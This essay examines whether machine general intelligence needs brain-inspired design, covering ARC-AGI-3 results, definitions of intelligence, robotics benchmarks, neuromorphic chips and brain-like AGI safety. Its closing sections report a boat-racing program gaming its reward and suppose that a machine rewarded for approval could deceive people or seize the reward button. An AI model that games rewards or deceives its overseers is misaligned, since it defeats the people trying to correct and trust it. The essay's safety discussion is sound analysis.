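The leading general models are now tested on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small interactive environments whose rules and goals aren't stated, so a system has to explore. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent at a cost of $26,000 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test, was a standard one that lets a model carry its own notes forward. With OpenAI's own harness, the same model scored 99.9 percent (Constantin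 (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100 percent with a similar harness. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called GPT-6 Astra's result impressive but not proof of general intelligence (Marcus (2026), *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

The 37-point gap between harnesses shows that such scores reflect the whole system, as HRM's did. Familiarity with the format can also help. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour scheme correctly in its reasoning, although nothing in their test had mentioned ARC or colours. They took this as a strong sign that the model's training had included ARC data.

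### How much credit the brain deserves

Of the three ideas that Wang and colleagues took from the brain, only recurrence held up. The analogy did contribute something, since HRM drew wide attention to looping and led to both TRM and the Universal Reasoning Model. But the Universal Transformer had already combined repeated layers with a learned halting rule, so engineers didn't need the analogy to find the idea. The two speeds, which made HRM distinctive, added at most a few points.

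The comparison with mice is the most instructive failure. Training produced a high-level state with more dimensions than the low-level one, much as in the mouse cortex. But when Ge and colleagues removed the high-level module, the system lost no accuracy on Sudoku, the task on which Wang and colleagues had measured the resemblance. The resemblance can therefore be real without explaining why the system works, though a reader of the original paper alone could easily have taken it as confirmation.

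A defender of the hierarchy can still point to the gap of about 5 points that ARC Prize measured. ARC Prize matched the two systems in parameters but not in computation, and it didn't tune the transformer. Running both on hidden ARC puzzles with equal computation and tuning would show whether the two modules account for any of the gap.

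## Whether general intelligence has to be explained through the brain

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, AXIOM and Monty all draw on ideas about how the brain works, with the aim of making machines more general. Whether a general machine needs such ideas depends first on what "general intelligence" means. Psychologists use the term for a pattern in human test scores, while AI researchers use it either for success in many environments or for efficiency in learning new skills.

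### Three meanings of the term

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this pattern with *g*, a single score calculated from a varied set of tests. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) reports that *g* typically accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in performance. People's ranking on *g* hardly changes when psychologists use different tests.

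Researchers looking for the basis of *g* in the brain have found many weak links. The correlation between *g* and total brain volume is about 0.3, so volume accounts for about 9 percent of the variance in *g*. Parieto-frontal integration theory, which rests on a review of 37 studies, attributes differences in *g* mainly to frontal, parietal and temporal regions. Multiple-demand theory similarly emphasises networks that help control many kinds of task, including one that links frontal and parietal regions, according to *Higher general intelligence is associated with stable, efficient, and typical dynamic functional brain connectivity patterns*.

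Buchanan and colleagues estimated the wiring between 85 brain regions in 38,824 people. For 72 of the regions, spread over every lobe, people had higher *g* on average when the region's surroundings were better connected. But the effects were small, with people one standard deviation above average on this measure scoring about 0.10 standard deviations higher on *g*. Correcting the wiring for the size of the regions reduced the figure to 0.03, so much of the link may reflect larger brains having more wiring.

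Even a complete map of *g* in the brain would explain only why some people score higher than others. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no *g*, but people could still reason, and scientists would still need to explain how. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports a similar factor in pigeons, which have no six-layered neocortex, so the factor doesn't seem to require a human brain.

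Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to define intelligence for any agent, including machines. After surveying some 70 informal definitions, they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula scores an agent $\pi$ by adding up its results over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

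Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for more. Suppose there are only two environments, with descriptions of 3 and 5 bits, so that their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.1 in the other scores 0.116. An agent that earns 0.5 in both scores 0.078, although its abilities are more even.

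No program can calculate $K$ in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that nobody can apply the formula directly to real agents. The formula still settles the question about the brain, because it counts only an agent's results. Legg and Hutter refused to include limits on time or computing power, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong".

François Chollet objects that anyone can buy high scores with enough preparation. In Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), skill is only the output of intelligence, and a fair measure has to take account of what a system knew beforehand and how much practice it had. Leaving out some weighting terms, his measure of intelligence on one task has this form:

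$$\text{intelligence} \propto \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

By Chollet's definition, if two systems reach the same skill on an equally difficult task, and one needed 2 units of prior knowledge and practice while the other needed 20, the first is ten times as intelligent on that task. Chollet wants general AI to start with roughly the knowledge that people start with, so that comparisons with people are fair. This ties his definition to human psychology, but it doesn't require a machine to work like a brain.

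The two definitions from AI research have opposite weaknesses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily meet them, while Chollet's may be so narrow that it measures only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Some systems have scored at or near 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so either they are close to general intelligence in Chollet's sense or the puzzles test something narrower.

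### The brain as a working example

The usual argument for studying the brain is that it is the only system known to have achieved general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick made this argument in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). There are a great many possible designs for an intelligent machine and probably few that work, so it makes sense to look for designs similar to one that does.

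Hassabis and colleagues expected neuroscience to help AI in two ways. It can suggest new algorithms, and it can support existing ones, because finding a known algorithm in the brain is a reason to think it belongs in a general system and to keep working on it. Their best example of the second is temporal-difference learning, which engineers already had when neuroscientists found its signature in dopamine neurons. Hassabis and colleagues treated biological plausibility as a guide and didn't require it.

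In their 2023 call for investment in NeuroAI, Zador and colleagues emphasised skills that animals share. Perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and language over a very short time, so they expected machines to need the older abilities first. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match the behaviour of the real one.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* goes further and hypothesises that a body is necessary for general intelligence, on the grounds that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. These examples show that intelligence is possible with a body, but not that it requires one. Every intelligent animal also eats and sleeps, which doesn't show that intelligence depends on eating or sleeping. The hypothesis could still be right, but the argument for it has to come from what bodies do for learning. It also has to account for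 language models, which have proved hard theorems after training mostly on text.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against relying on the brain comes from Richard Sutton, a co-inventor of temporal-difference learning. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he described a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Later, general methods that can use more computing power outperform that program by a wide margin.

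Sutton had two such methods in mind, search and learning. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how strong players think. He saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, and that engineers should build in only the means of discovering them.

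The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days that people were still supplying insight, for instance in the design of convolutional networks. Evidence since then suggests that both were partly right, and that built-in knowledge helps most when experience is scarce. Vision transformers leave out most of the convolutional design, but they need more training images to match the brain as closely as convolutional networks do. AXIOM beat general-purpose agents in a contest of only 10,000 steps, probably mostly because it had built-in knowledge about objects.

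Sutton's lesson also leaves room for neuroscience. He objected to programming in what people know, as Spaun does with its hand-written rules for each task. A learning rule copied from the brain would be the kind of general method he recommended, and his own learning rule came from research on animal behaviour. Some neuroscientists have applied the lesson to their own field. An essay in The Transmitter, with comments from nine experts, urges neuroscientists to train large models on vast amounts of neural data.

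### One function, many mechanisms

Philosophers have an older reason to doubt that intelligence must be explained through the brain. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain, though its nervous system is very different from a mammal's. Pain therefore can't be one particular state of a mammalian brain. It must be whatever plays a certain role, such as responding to injury and prompting escape, and different machinery could play that role. Marr used the cash register to make the same point about addition, which different machines can do in different ways.

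William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that the argument depends on comparing a coarse description of the mind with a detailed description of the brain. An octopus's pain may also differ from a person's when described in detail, and their nervous systems have a good deal in common when described broadly. Neuroscientists learn about human brains by studying other species, which would make little sense if each species' brain worked in an unrelated way.

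Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins have argued that difficult problems have few solutions. Many kinds of system can tell light from dark, but a system that does everything a visual cortex does may have to work much as the cortex does. If so, engineers who pursue only performance will end up building something like a brain.

The vision networks described earlier count against the strongest form of this idea, since the most accurate ones match the inferior temporal cortex less well than moderately accurate ones do. Cao and Yamins could answer that labelling photographs is too easy a task to force a single solution. The idea therefore remains open, but supporting it would take a harder task on which networks keep matching the brain better as they become more accurate.

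Putnam's argument, even if sound, shows only that a general machine does not need a brain's parts. An engineer could still find the right algorithm faster by studying the brain than by guessing.

### Causal models and learning from few examples

Some of the sharpest criticism of neural networks came from researchers who wanted to copy the mind without starting from neurons. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that people understand the world by building causal models of it. These models draw on an early understanding of how objects and other people behave, and people combine parts of the models to make sense of new things.

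"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses the Atari game Frostbite as an example. The deep Q-network played it for about 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as the human tester, but scored less than a tenth as much. People can also change goals immediately. Someone who has learned Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score or finish just ahead of a friend, whereas the network would need retraining for each new goal.

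Lake and colleagues considered the objection that a theory of intelligence should start from neural networks because brains are made of neurons. They replied that scientists knew too little about how neurons support thought to rule out richer models on that basis. They considered cognitive psychology a better guide to general intelligence than neuroscience.

A group at DeepMind that included Botvinick, Kumaran and Hassabis broadly agreed about which abilities mattered, but wanted machines to learn them instead of having engineers build them in. Language models have since supported much of this reply. They can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt and switch goals when a user asks. But they can do this only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which would count as experience under Chollet's definition. Good prediction also does not guarantee a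 causal model, as the results from networks trained on simulated orbits show.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

The brain can guide engineers only if neuroscientists can work out how it functions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a device that people already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles, and simulated its 3,510 transistors as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

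"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which transistors were removed one at a time from a simulated chip running video games, much as researchers study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were essential for only one game, so a naive observer might have concluded that there were "Donkey Kong transistors". But a transistor contributes to a much more basic operation, such as adding two binary digits, and the games depended on that operation in different ways.

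They also found transistors whose switching seemed tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as V1 neurons are tuned to the angle of an edge. This too was misleading, since none of these transistors serves to represent brightness. Analyzing all the transistors together did identify the chip's clock and the signal that controls reading from and writing to memory. But no method revealed how the chip fetches an instruction and carries it out, which is what an engineer would mean by understanding it.

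The comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscience. A game is stored in the computer's memory, so studying the processor alone could not explain Donkey Kong. In a brain, what an animal has learned lies largely in the same synapses that do the processing. Jonas and Kording also used only three behaviours and didn't design them to test a hypothesis. The research on the language network used dozens of tasks that shared some features and differed in others. A test with many programs, some needing addition and some not, would soon have shown that the "Donkey Kong transistors" were not specific to that game.

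Their criticism still applies to studies that record many neurons and look for patterns without a theory to test. They proposed trying out methods on systems where the answer is already known, which is easier now than in 2017 because researchers can inspect and alter every part of an artificial network.

### Performance is not a theory

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues accept that cognition may be a form of computation, but deny that a machine is a theory of how people think just because it behaves like a person. A theory has to identify a capacity people have and explain it, while a trained network may produce similar behaviour by any means.

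Van Rooij and colleagues backed this up with a proof. In it, an engineer has samples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with a suitable response, and can use any learning method. The engineer only has to find a program of limited length that responds slightly better than chance. They proved that, under standard assumptions in the theory of computation, no method can reliably do this in a feasible amount of time for every possible pattern of behaviour. They concluded that the human-like systems companies expect to build soon will be "decoys".

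In a reply later that year, Michael Guerzhoy identified the words "every possible pattern" as the weak point. The proof allows behaviour to follow any pattern, including ones designed to defeat a learner. But human behaviour follows one particular set of patterns, and a given learning method may suit it. Similarly, in route planning, no known method quickly finds the shortest tour of every possible set of cities, yet software routinely finds excellent tours of real ones.

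Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against using the theorem to predict what machines can do. Language models already predict human text far better than chance. But the objection doesn't refute the argument about theories, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Centaur's inhuman memory for digits illustrates that argument well, although its developers also showed that such a model can help researchers improve a theory.

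### Whether brains compute at all

Other critics reject the premise, which van Rooij and colleagues share with the rest of the field, that cognition is computation. The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave the standard illustration in 1995, using James Watt's governor for steam engines. A programmer might control an engine by measuring its speed, comparing this with the desired speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. Watt instead attached two weighted arms to a spindle that the engine turned. When the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards and partly closed the valve, which slowed the engine. The arms and engine influence each other continuously, without separate steps or symbols. Van Gelder suggested that cognition might be more like the governor than like a program.

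Two critics have recently revived the dispute. In Middlebrooks's interview *Romain Brette reveals fundamental flaws in commonly assumed neuroscience concepts* (2026), Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, holds that coding, representation, computation and prediction can't explain cognition, and that theorists should start from the processes that keep organisms alive. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, the guest in Cooperrider's *Why the brain is not a computer* (2026), began by building computational models of cells in the visual system. In her 2024 book, *The Brain Abstracted*, she treats the computer as a simplifying analogy for the brain, which scientists are wrong to take literally.

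In December 2026 the neuroscientists Luiz Pessoa and Xaq Pitkow and the philosopher Luis Favela debated the question on a podcast, The Transmitter's *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026). In an earlier interview, Middlebrooks's *Xaq Pitkow shares his principles for studying cognition in our imperfect brains* (2025), Pitkow gave one reason to look for computational principles. Evolution leaves behind a lot of clumsy improvisation, and he thinks we can understand only the principles beneath it. His reason doesn't guarantee that such principles exist.

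A more direct reply is to specify when a physical system computes. Without such a rule, saying that a system computes is empty, because someone with enough ingenuity could describe a rock as computing. Nima Dehghani's *What makes computation possible in brains?* (The Transmitter, 2026) gives a formal account of how computation can arise in physical systems and of what more a system needs for biological agency. On a broad enough definition, even Watt's governor computes, because the angle of its arms carries information about speed and the valve uses it. The critics would answer that calling this computation adds nothing to the equations of motion.

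Whether the brain computes matters less for machine intelligence than the papers' titles suggest. An ordinary computer can simulate an engine's governor and use the simulation to control a real engine, whether or not the governor computes. If Brette is right, cognitive computation would be a poor explanation of the brain, but it could still be a good way to build machines.

### What citations show about influence

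Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra traced citations between neuroscience and AI to measure what neuroscience has contributed to AI so far. He reported in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the connection is real and growing but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly borrow tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers borrow from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte thinks that recent AI achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience in how they work, though he still regards the brain as the only fully general intelligence known.

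An earlier study, *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019), similarly found that AI research relied less and less on psychology and cognitive science, while industrial laboratories played a growing part.

The Transmitter published two commentaries on Duarte's analysis. One argues that the rising number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience is a substantial influence in itself, and that many design choices in current AI parallel properties of the brain. But the number of such papers can rise while their share of all AI papers falls. If, say, 100 of 1,000 papers drew on neuroscience in one year and 300 of 10,000 did later, the number would have tripled while the share fell from 10 to 3 percent. The share is a better measure of how much the field as a whole depends on the brain, though the number is more useful for judging whether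 neuroscience still has anything to contribute. The parallels are weaker evidence than either, since engineers may arrive at similar designs without drawing on neuroscience.

The other commentary holds that citations may underestimate the influence, and proposes following the people who carried ideas between the fields. Hassabis and Kumaran, for example, both trained in neuroscience before they worked on the deep Q-network. According to the Picower Institute at MIT, Botvinick credited a paper on replay from Matthew Wilson's laboratory there with directly influencing how programmers design learning algorithms. The institute has an interest in reporting this, and Lin had given practical reasons for replay before that paper appeared.

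Citations can understate or overstate how much a system owes to brain research. Few engineers who use a convolutional network cite Hubel and Wiesel, so citation counts miss the oldest influences. According to The Transmitter, John von Neumann devoted a chapter of his 1945 report on the EDVAC to whether the machine was sufficiently brain-like, yet almost nobody who designs a computer today would mention it. A citation may also be a courtesy or a justification after the fact, as the deep Q-network's reference to the 1995 theory of memory partly was. Ablations are a better test of whether a borrowed idea matters to a particular system, but they don't show who thought of it.

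David Sussillo is a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. In his interview with The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), he says AI and neuroscience have grown apart. He thinks AI is more likely to help neuroscience in the short term, but that neuroscience may still offer AI new ideas in the long term. Duarte's figures fit the short-term forecast. The long-term one depends on whether the brain has abilities that scaling up current methods won't supply.

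## What brain-based accounts predict for machines

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, describes three gaps in AI. AI systems struggle to act in the physical world. They stop learning after training and fail when conditions change. They also need far more energy and data than brains do. Anthony Zador, Jean-Marc Fellous, Terrence Sejnowski and their co-authors think that scaling alone is unlikely to close these gaps, and they recommend principles from neuroscience for each.

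A recommendation becomes a prediction only when it includes a comparison, ideally with a system that lacks only the recommended part. The table lists a proposed comparison for each main principle.

| Principle | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Design a robot's body and controller together | Such robots handle new objects after much less training than robots with standard bodies | One controller moves cheaply between very different bodies and performs as well |
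| Learn by predicting the results of one's own actions | Robots trained without these predictions fail on new objects | Training on recorded text and video is enough |
| Learn at several speeds, with signals that control when to learn | The system improves for years in use, and a copy with one speed does not | A network with one speed, or with fixed weights and written notes, does as well |
| Put fast reflexes beneath slow planning | Layered robots fail more safely than single networks under the same disturbances | Single networks are equally safe |
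| Compute only when a signal arrives | Chips that do this use much less energy on ordinary AI tasks than other chips of the same generation | The saving disappears at equal accuracy |

Matching an AI weakness with a brain function is, on its own, weak evidence that machines need parts modelled on the brain. *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi, 2025) matches seven weaknesses with brain functions, and proposes the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia as the basis for better multi-step reasoning. Language models improved at multi-step reasoning through further training, without parts modelled on either area.

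### Acting in the physical world

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers are good at things people find difficult, such as chess, and bad at things people find effortless, such as walking. Zador and his co-authors think this still holds. They point out that AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. A robot must act in real time on incomplete information, and it can't undo its mistakes. They also think that knowledge from text is shallow. A child lifts things for months before learning the word "heavy", while a language model learns only which words occur near it.

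The embodied Turing test, from the 2023 call for investment in NeuroAI, is meant to measure this gap. It adapts Alan Turing's original test, which compares a machine's conversation with a person's, to compare how an artificial animal and a living one behave. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump between trees. Researchers would start with simpler animals and move on to more complex ones.

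Like Turing's test, it measures only behaviour. An ordinary network has already learned to walk and fly in a simulated fly's body without a connectome. A pass would therefore show that the gap had closed, but not whether neuroscience was responsible.

The robot tests of late 2026 use human chores instead. The test closest to the dinner-table example is *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted each task in ten new scenes.

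GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and the second-best model, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra made no errors in playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Zador et al. are still right about the dishes, but their explanation now looks weaker, because models that had learned mainly from static data could direct a body after very little practice. That was shown in simulators, which reproduce cloth and contact less accurately than rigid motion, so the results might differ in a real kitchen.

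Another approach uses vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the method's breakthrough to RT-2, a Google model from July 2023. RT-2 represented each movement as a short string of whole numbers, so a network that predicted text could predict movements in the same way.

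*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model of this kind in November. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent, while the earlier model had always failed at both. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets from bins and placed them in the order the line needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time.

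凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long the test lasted. If the 96 percent refers to single brackets, the robot would complete a set of twenty without error only 44 percent of the time. One model tracked the overall job and another moved the arms and hands, which resembles the layering that Zador and his co-authors recommend. However, they want the lower level to use control theory with formal safety guarantees, and both levels of this system are learned. Testing a single model on both jobs would show whether the division helps.

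Another contest, RoboColiseum, provides some evidence about learning from one's own actions. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that, in simulation, four language models did better than dedicated robot programs at following instructions and judging space. All four did worse than one dedicated program at tasks that involve handling objects, such as opening doors or pouring. In one task, a model recognised a pot but gripped it badly until it was instructed to hold the handles. This fits the argument about the word "heavy", except that a few more words supplied the missing knowledge.

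The researchers also removed parts of the control software. When they removed feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6. Comparing intended with actual results clearly matters, but engineers have used feedback since Watt's governor, so this result doesn't show that a robot has to learn by prediction. Zador and his co-authors themselves call the direct evidence for predictive coding contested.

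Robot control is also improving fast. Language models now rank first and second in an index of robot-control programs, ahead of every program designed specifically for the task, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best program completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in one year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. But most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

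The case for designing body and controller together has also weakened. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a model that adapts to new robot bodies with a few hours of data. The body could still matter through touch, since a human fingertip has about 240 touch receptors per square centimetre. A direct test would be to have the same controller wash dishes using hands with and without dense touch sensors.

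### Learning after training

To make learning less brittle, Zador and his co-authors recommend drawing on the fast and slow memory systems of the hippocampus and neocortex, and on signals such as dopamine that control when and how much to learn. They also suggest layers that work at different speeds. For example, the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns takes about 10 milliseconds, which is too fast for the cortex to take part. New glasses make the reflex inaccurate, so the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days and then transfers the correction to the faster circuit.

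The main alternative is a network with fixed weights that keeps notes, as the models did in the humanoid test. Zador and his co-authors call such methods workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning". In RoboColiseum, a system with a record of its earlier attempts put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without the record, it succeeded in two and kept repeating the same failed movement in the others. Four layouts are too few to measure the effect, but an ordinary software record was enough to supply the memory. If notes let systems keep improving for years, the distinction between simulated and real learning will matter little to engineers.

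Zador and his co-authors also claim, too strongly, that a language model that invents facts has no internal signal that anything is wrong. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers were right, though less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of question.

### Energy and event-driven chips

Training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, according to Zador et al., while a brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate a brain uses 175 kilowatt-hours a year, so training one model takes as much energy as about 14,000 brains use in their first twenty years.

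This comparison is less informative than it looks because developers train a model once and can then run many copies, while every person has to learn separately. If a model gave a trillion answers, training would add only 0.05 watt-hours to each. The 20-watt figure for the brain also leaves out the energy that evolution used to shape the brain's initial wiring, and the energy used by the body the brain depends on, which is several times the brain's own.

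Running a model can even take less energy than a brain uses on the same task. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. A person who spent ten minutes writing the same answer would use more than 3 watt-hours in the brain alone. But long tasks take a model far more energy than a median prompt, and no comparison is possible for tasks that it can't do at all, such as loading a dishwasher.

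The argument about hardware is stronger. Most computers keep memory and processor apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. Synapses in the brain both store information and help process it. Brain activity is also sparse, with only a small fraction of neurons active at any moment, whereas a standard language model uses billions of weights at every step. Event-driven chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 copy this sparseness with artificial neurons that send spikes, and each connection computes only when a spike arrives.

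Suppose 1,000 units each connect to 1,000 others. An ordinary chip performs a million multiplications to pass on their activity. If only 2 percent of the units spike, an event-driven chip has to process only 20,000 connections. But a spike carries much less information than a number, so the network may have to run for many time steps to give an equally accurate answer. If a share $s$ of the units spikes at each of $T$ steps, then

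$$\frac{\text{operations on the event-driven chip}}{\text{operations on the ordinary chip}} = sT$$

When $s$ is 0.02, the advantage in the number of operations disappears at 50 steps. Each operation can still use less energy, because adding takes less energy than multiplying.

The measured gains depend heavily on the task. In 2019 Eliasmith and Choo, who had worked on Spaun, and two colleagues ran a small network that listens for a spoken phrase on the first Loihi chip. At equal accuracy, Loihi used about a hundredth as much energy per decision as a graphics processor, the usual chip for AI, and about a fifth as much as the best low-power alternative. The second comparison is fairer because graphics processors are inefficient when they handle one small input at a time.

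In 2021 Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed results on Loihi and found little or no benefit for conventional deep networks, but savings of orders of magnitude on certain problems for networks that used feedback and the timing of spikes. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a small language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. The model used half as much energy as a transformer on a graphics processor for portable devices and ran up to three times as fast.

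Keeping memory next to the processor can save energy even without spikes. Modha's group at IBM built a chip called NorthPole this way. In 2023 they reported that, on a standard network for recognising photographs, it processed 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a graphics processor made with comparable technology. This brain-like arrangement of memory has therefore helped with conventional networks, whereas spikes have mostly helped with specialised tasks.

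Zador and his colleagues set a long-term target of building, within 10 to 20 years, a machine that matches today's large computing clusters on less than a kilowatt. Halving a small model's energy use falls far short of that.

### Built-in drives and the reward function

The long-term plans in *NeuroAI and Beyond* also include robots with internal goals, like those that lead toddlers to avoid hot stoves and seek comfort. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, worked out what giving a machine such goals would involve in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of essays from 2022. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

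Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up about 96 percent of the brain's volume. He thinks it starts life with no useful knowledge and learns everything from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is wired by the genes. It monitors states such as hunger and pain, has simple detectors of its own for things such as faces, and sends the learning part signals that mark what was good or bad.

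Suppose a hungry person thinks of fetching some cake. Learned circuits predict what the steering part would register if the person did so, such as a sweet taste. The steering part combines this prediction with the person's current hunger and, if the result is favourable, lets the thought continue and lead to action. The actual taste then corrects the prediction. The steering part doesn't need a concept of cake, which matters because genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent cake.

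Byrnes concludes that engineers might copy the learning part without copying the drives that evolution gave people, such as concern for others. The machine would then be very capable, and its goals would come from whatever reward function its designers wrote. Nobody knows how to write one that reliably produces good motives.

Reward functions have produced unintended behavior even in simple settings. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle a lagoon where the targets reappeared, catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race. A capable machine rewarded for people's approval instead might learn to obtain it by deceiving them or by taking control of the button that records it.

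One objection to Byrnes comes from neuroscience. Zador has long argued that animals learn quickly because evolution shaped their brains' wiring in advance, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* describes edge detectors in the visual cortex that exist before any task-specific learning. If evolution can also build concepts or values into the cortex, engineers may have another way to give machines goals. Byrnes can answer that edge detectors might be learned before birth from spontaneous activity in the retina, and that innate behaviour comes from the steering part of the brain. Finding a specific concept in the cortex that could not have been learned would be strong evidence against him.

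Alex Turner, another safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than becoming what the trained system wants. A system that receives approval for honest answers might therefore become honest. His argument weakens the claim that a machine will try to seize the button. But it also means designers can't infer a system's goals from its reward function, so they would still need to know which rewards produce which motives.

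The most practical objection is that current AI isn't built this way. Language models learn first from human writing, so they pick up much of how people think and what they value before any training with rewards. Byrnes accepts this difference, but expects the most capable systems to rely more on learning from their own experience. Sutton and David Silver called for such systems in 2025, and Byrnes replied that their plan didn't solve how to design the reward function. His warning therefore applies more strongly the more a system's abilities come from reinforcement learning. If a powerful agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning with a simple reward behaved well even when it could cheat undetected, that would be good evidence against him.

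### Neuroscience for AI safety

Patrick Mineault and colleagues made a broader case in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), with seven proposals that include copying how sensory systems represent the world, training AI on brain recordings, simulating whole animals in virtual bodies, and using neuroscientists' methods to find out what happens inside artificial networks. They also propose working out the brain's loss functions, the quantities its learning reduces.

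The evidence for these proposals is uneven. Adding a simulated V1 made vision networks more robust, but training networks on brain recordings changed them very little, and simulated flies still fall over. People are not reliably safe either, so a machine that copied them closely could also copy their cruelty or ambition.

Working out the brain's loss functions comes closest to the problem Byrnes is working on. He wants researchers to prioritise the steering part, because understanding the drives would help engineers choose machines' goals, while understanding the learning part would help them build more powerful machines. Adam Marblestone, who worked on *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, has drawn attention to Byrnes's account and cited atlases of brain cells that show many more cell types in the steering areas than in the cortex. This is consistent with the steering part being full of specialised,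 inherited circuits, but these areas also control breathing, hormones and body temperature, which might require many cell types anyway.

Researchers have begun to trace individual drives to specific neurons. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues described neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that become active when a mouse is alone, and others that respond when it rejoins its companions. Together these neurons regulate the need for company much as other circuits regulate hunger, and touch is important in satisfying that need. An engineer could write a similar rule for a machine, but the rule would make the machine seek company without making it care what happens to the people it was with.
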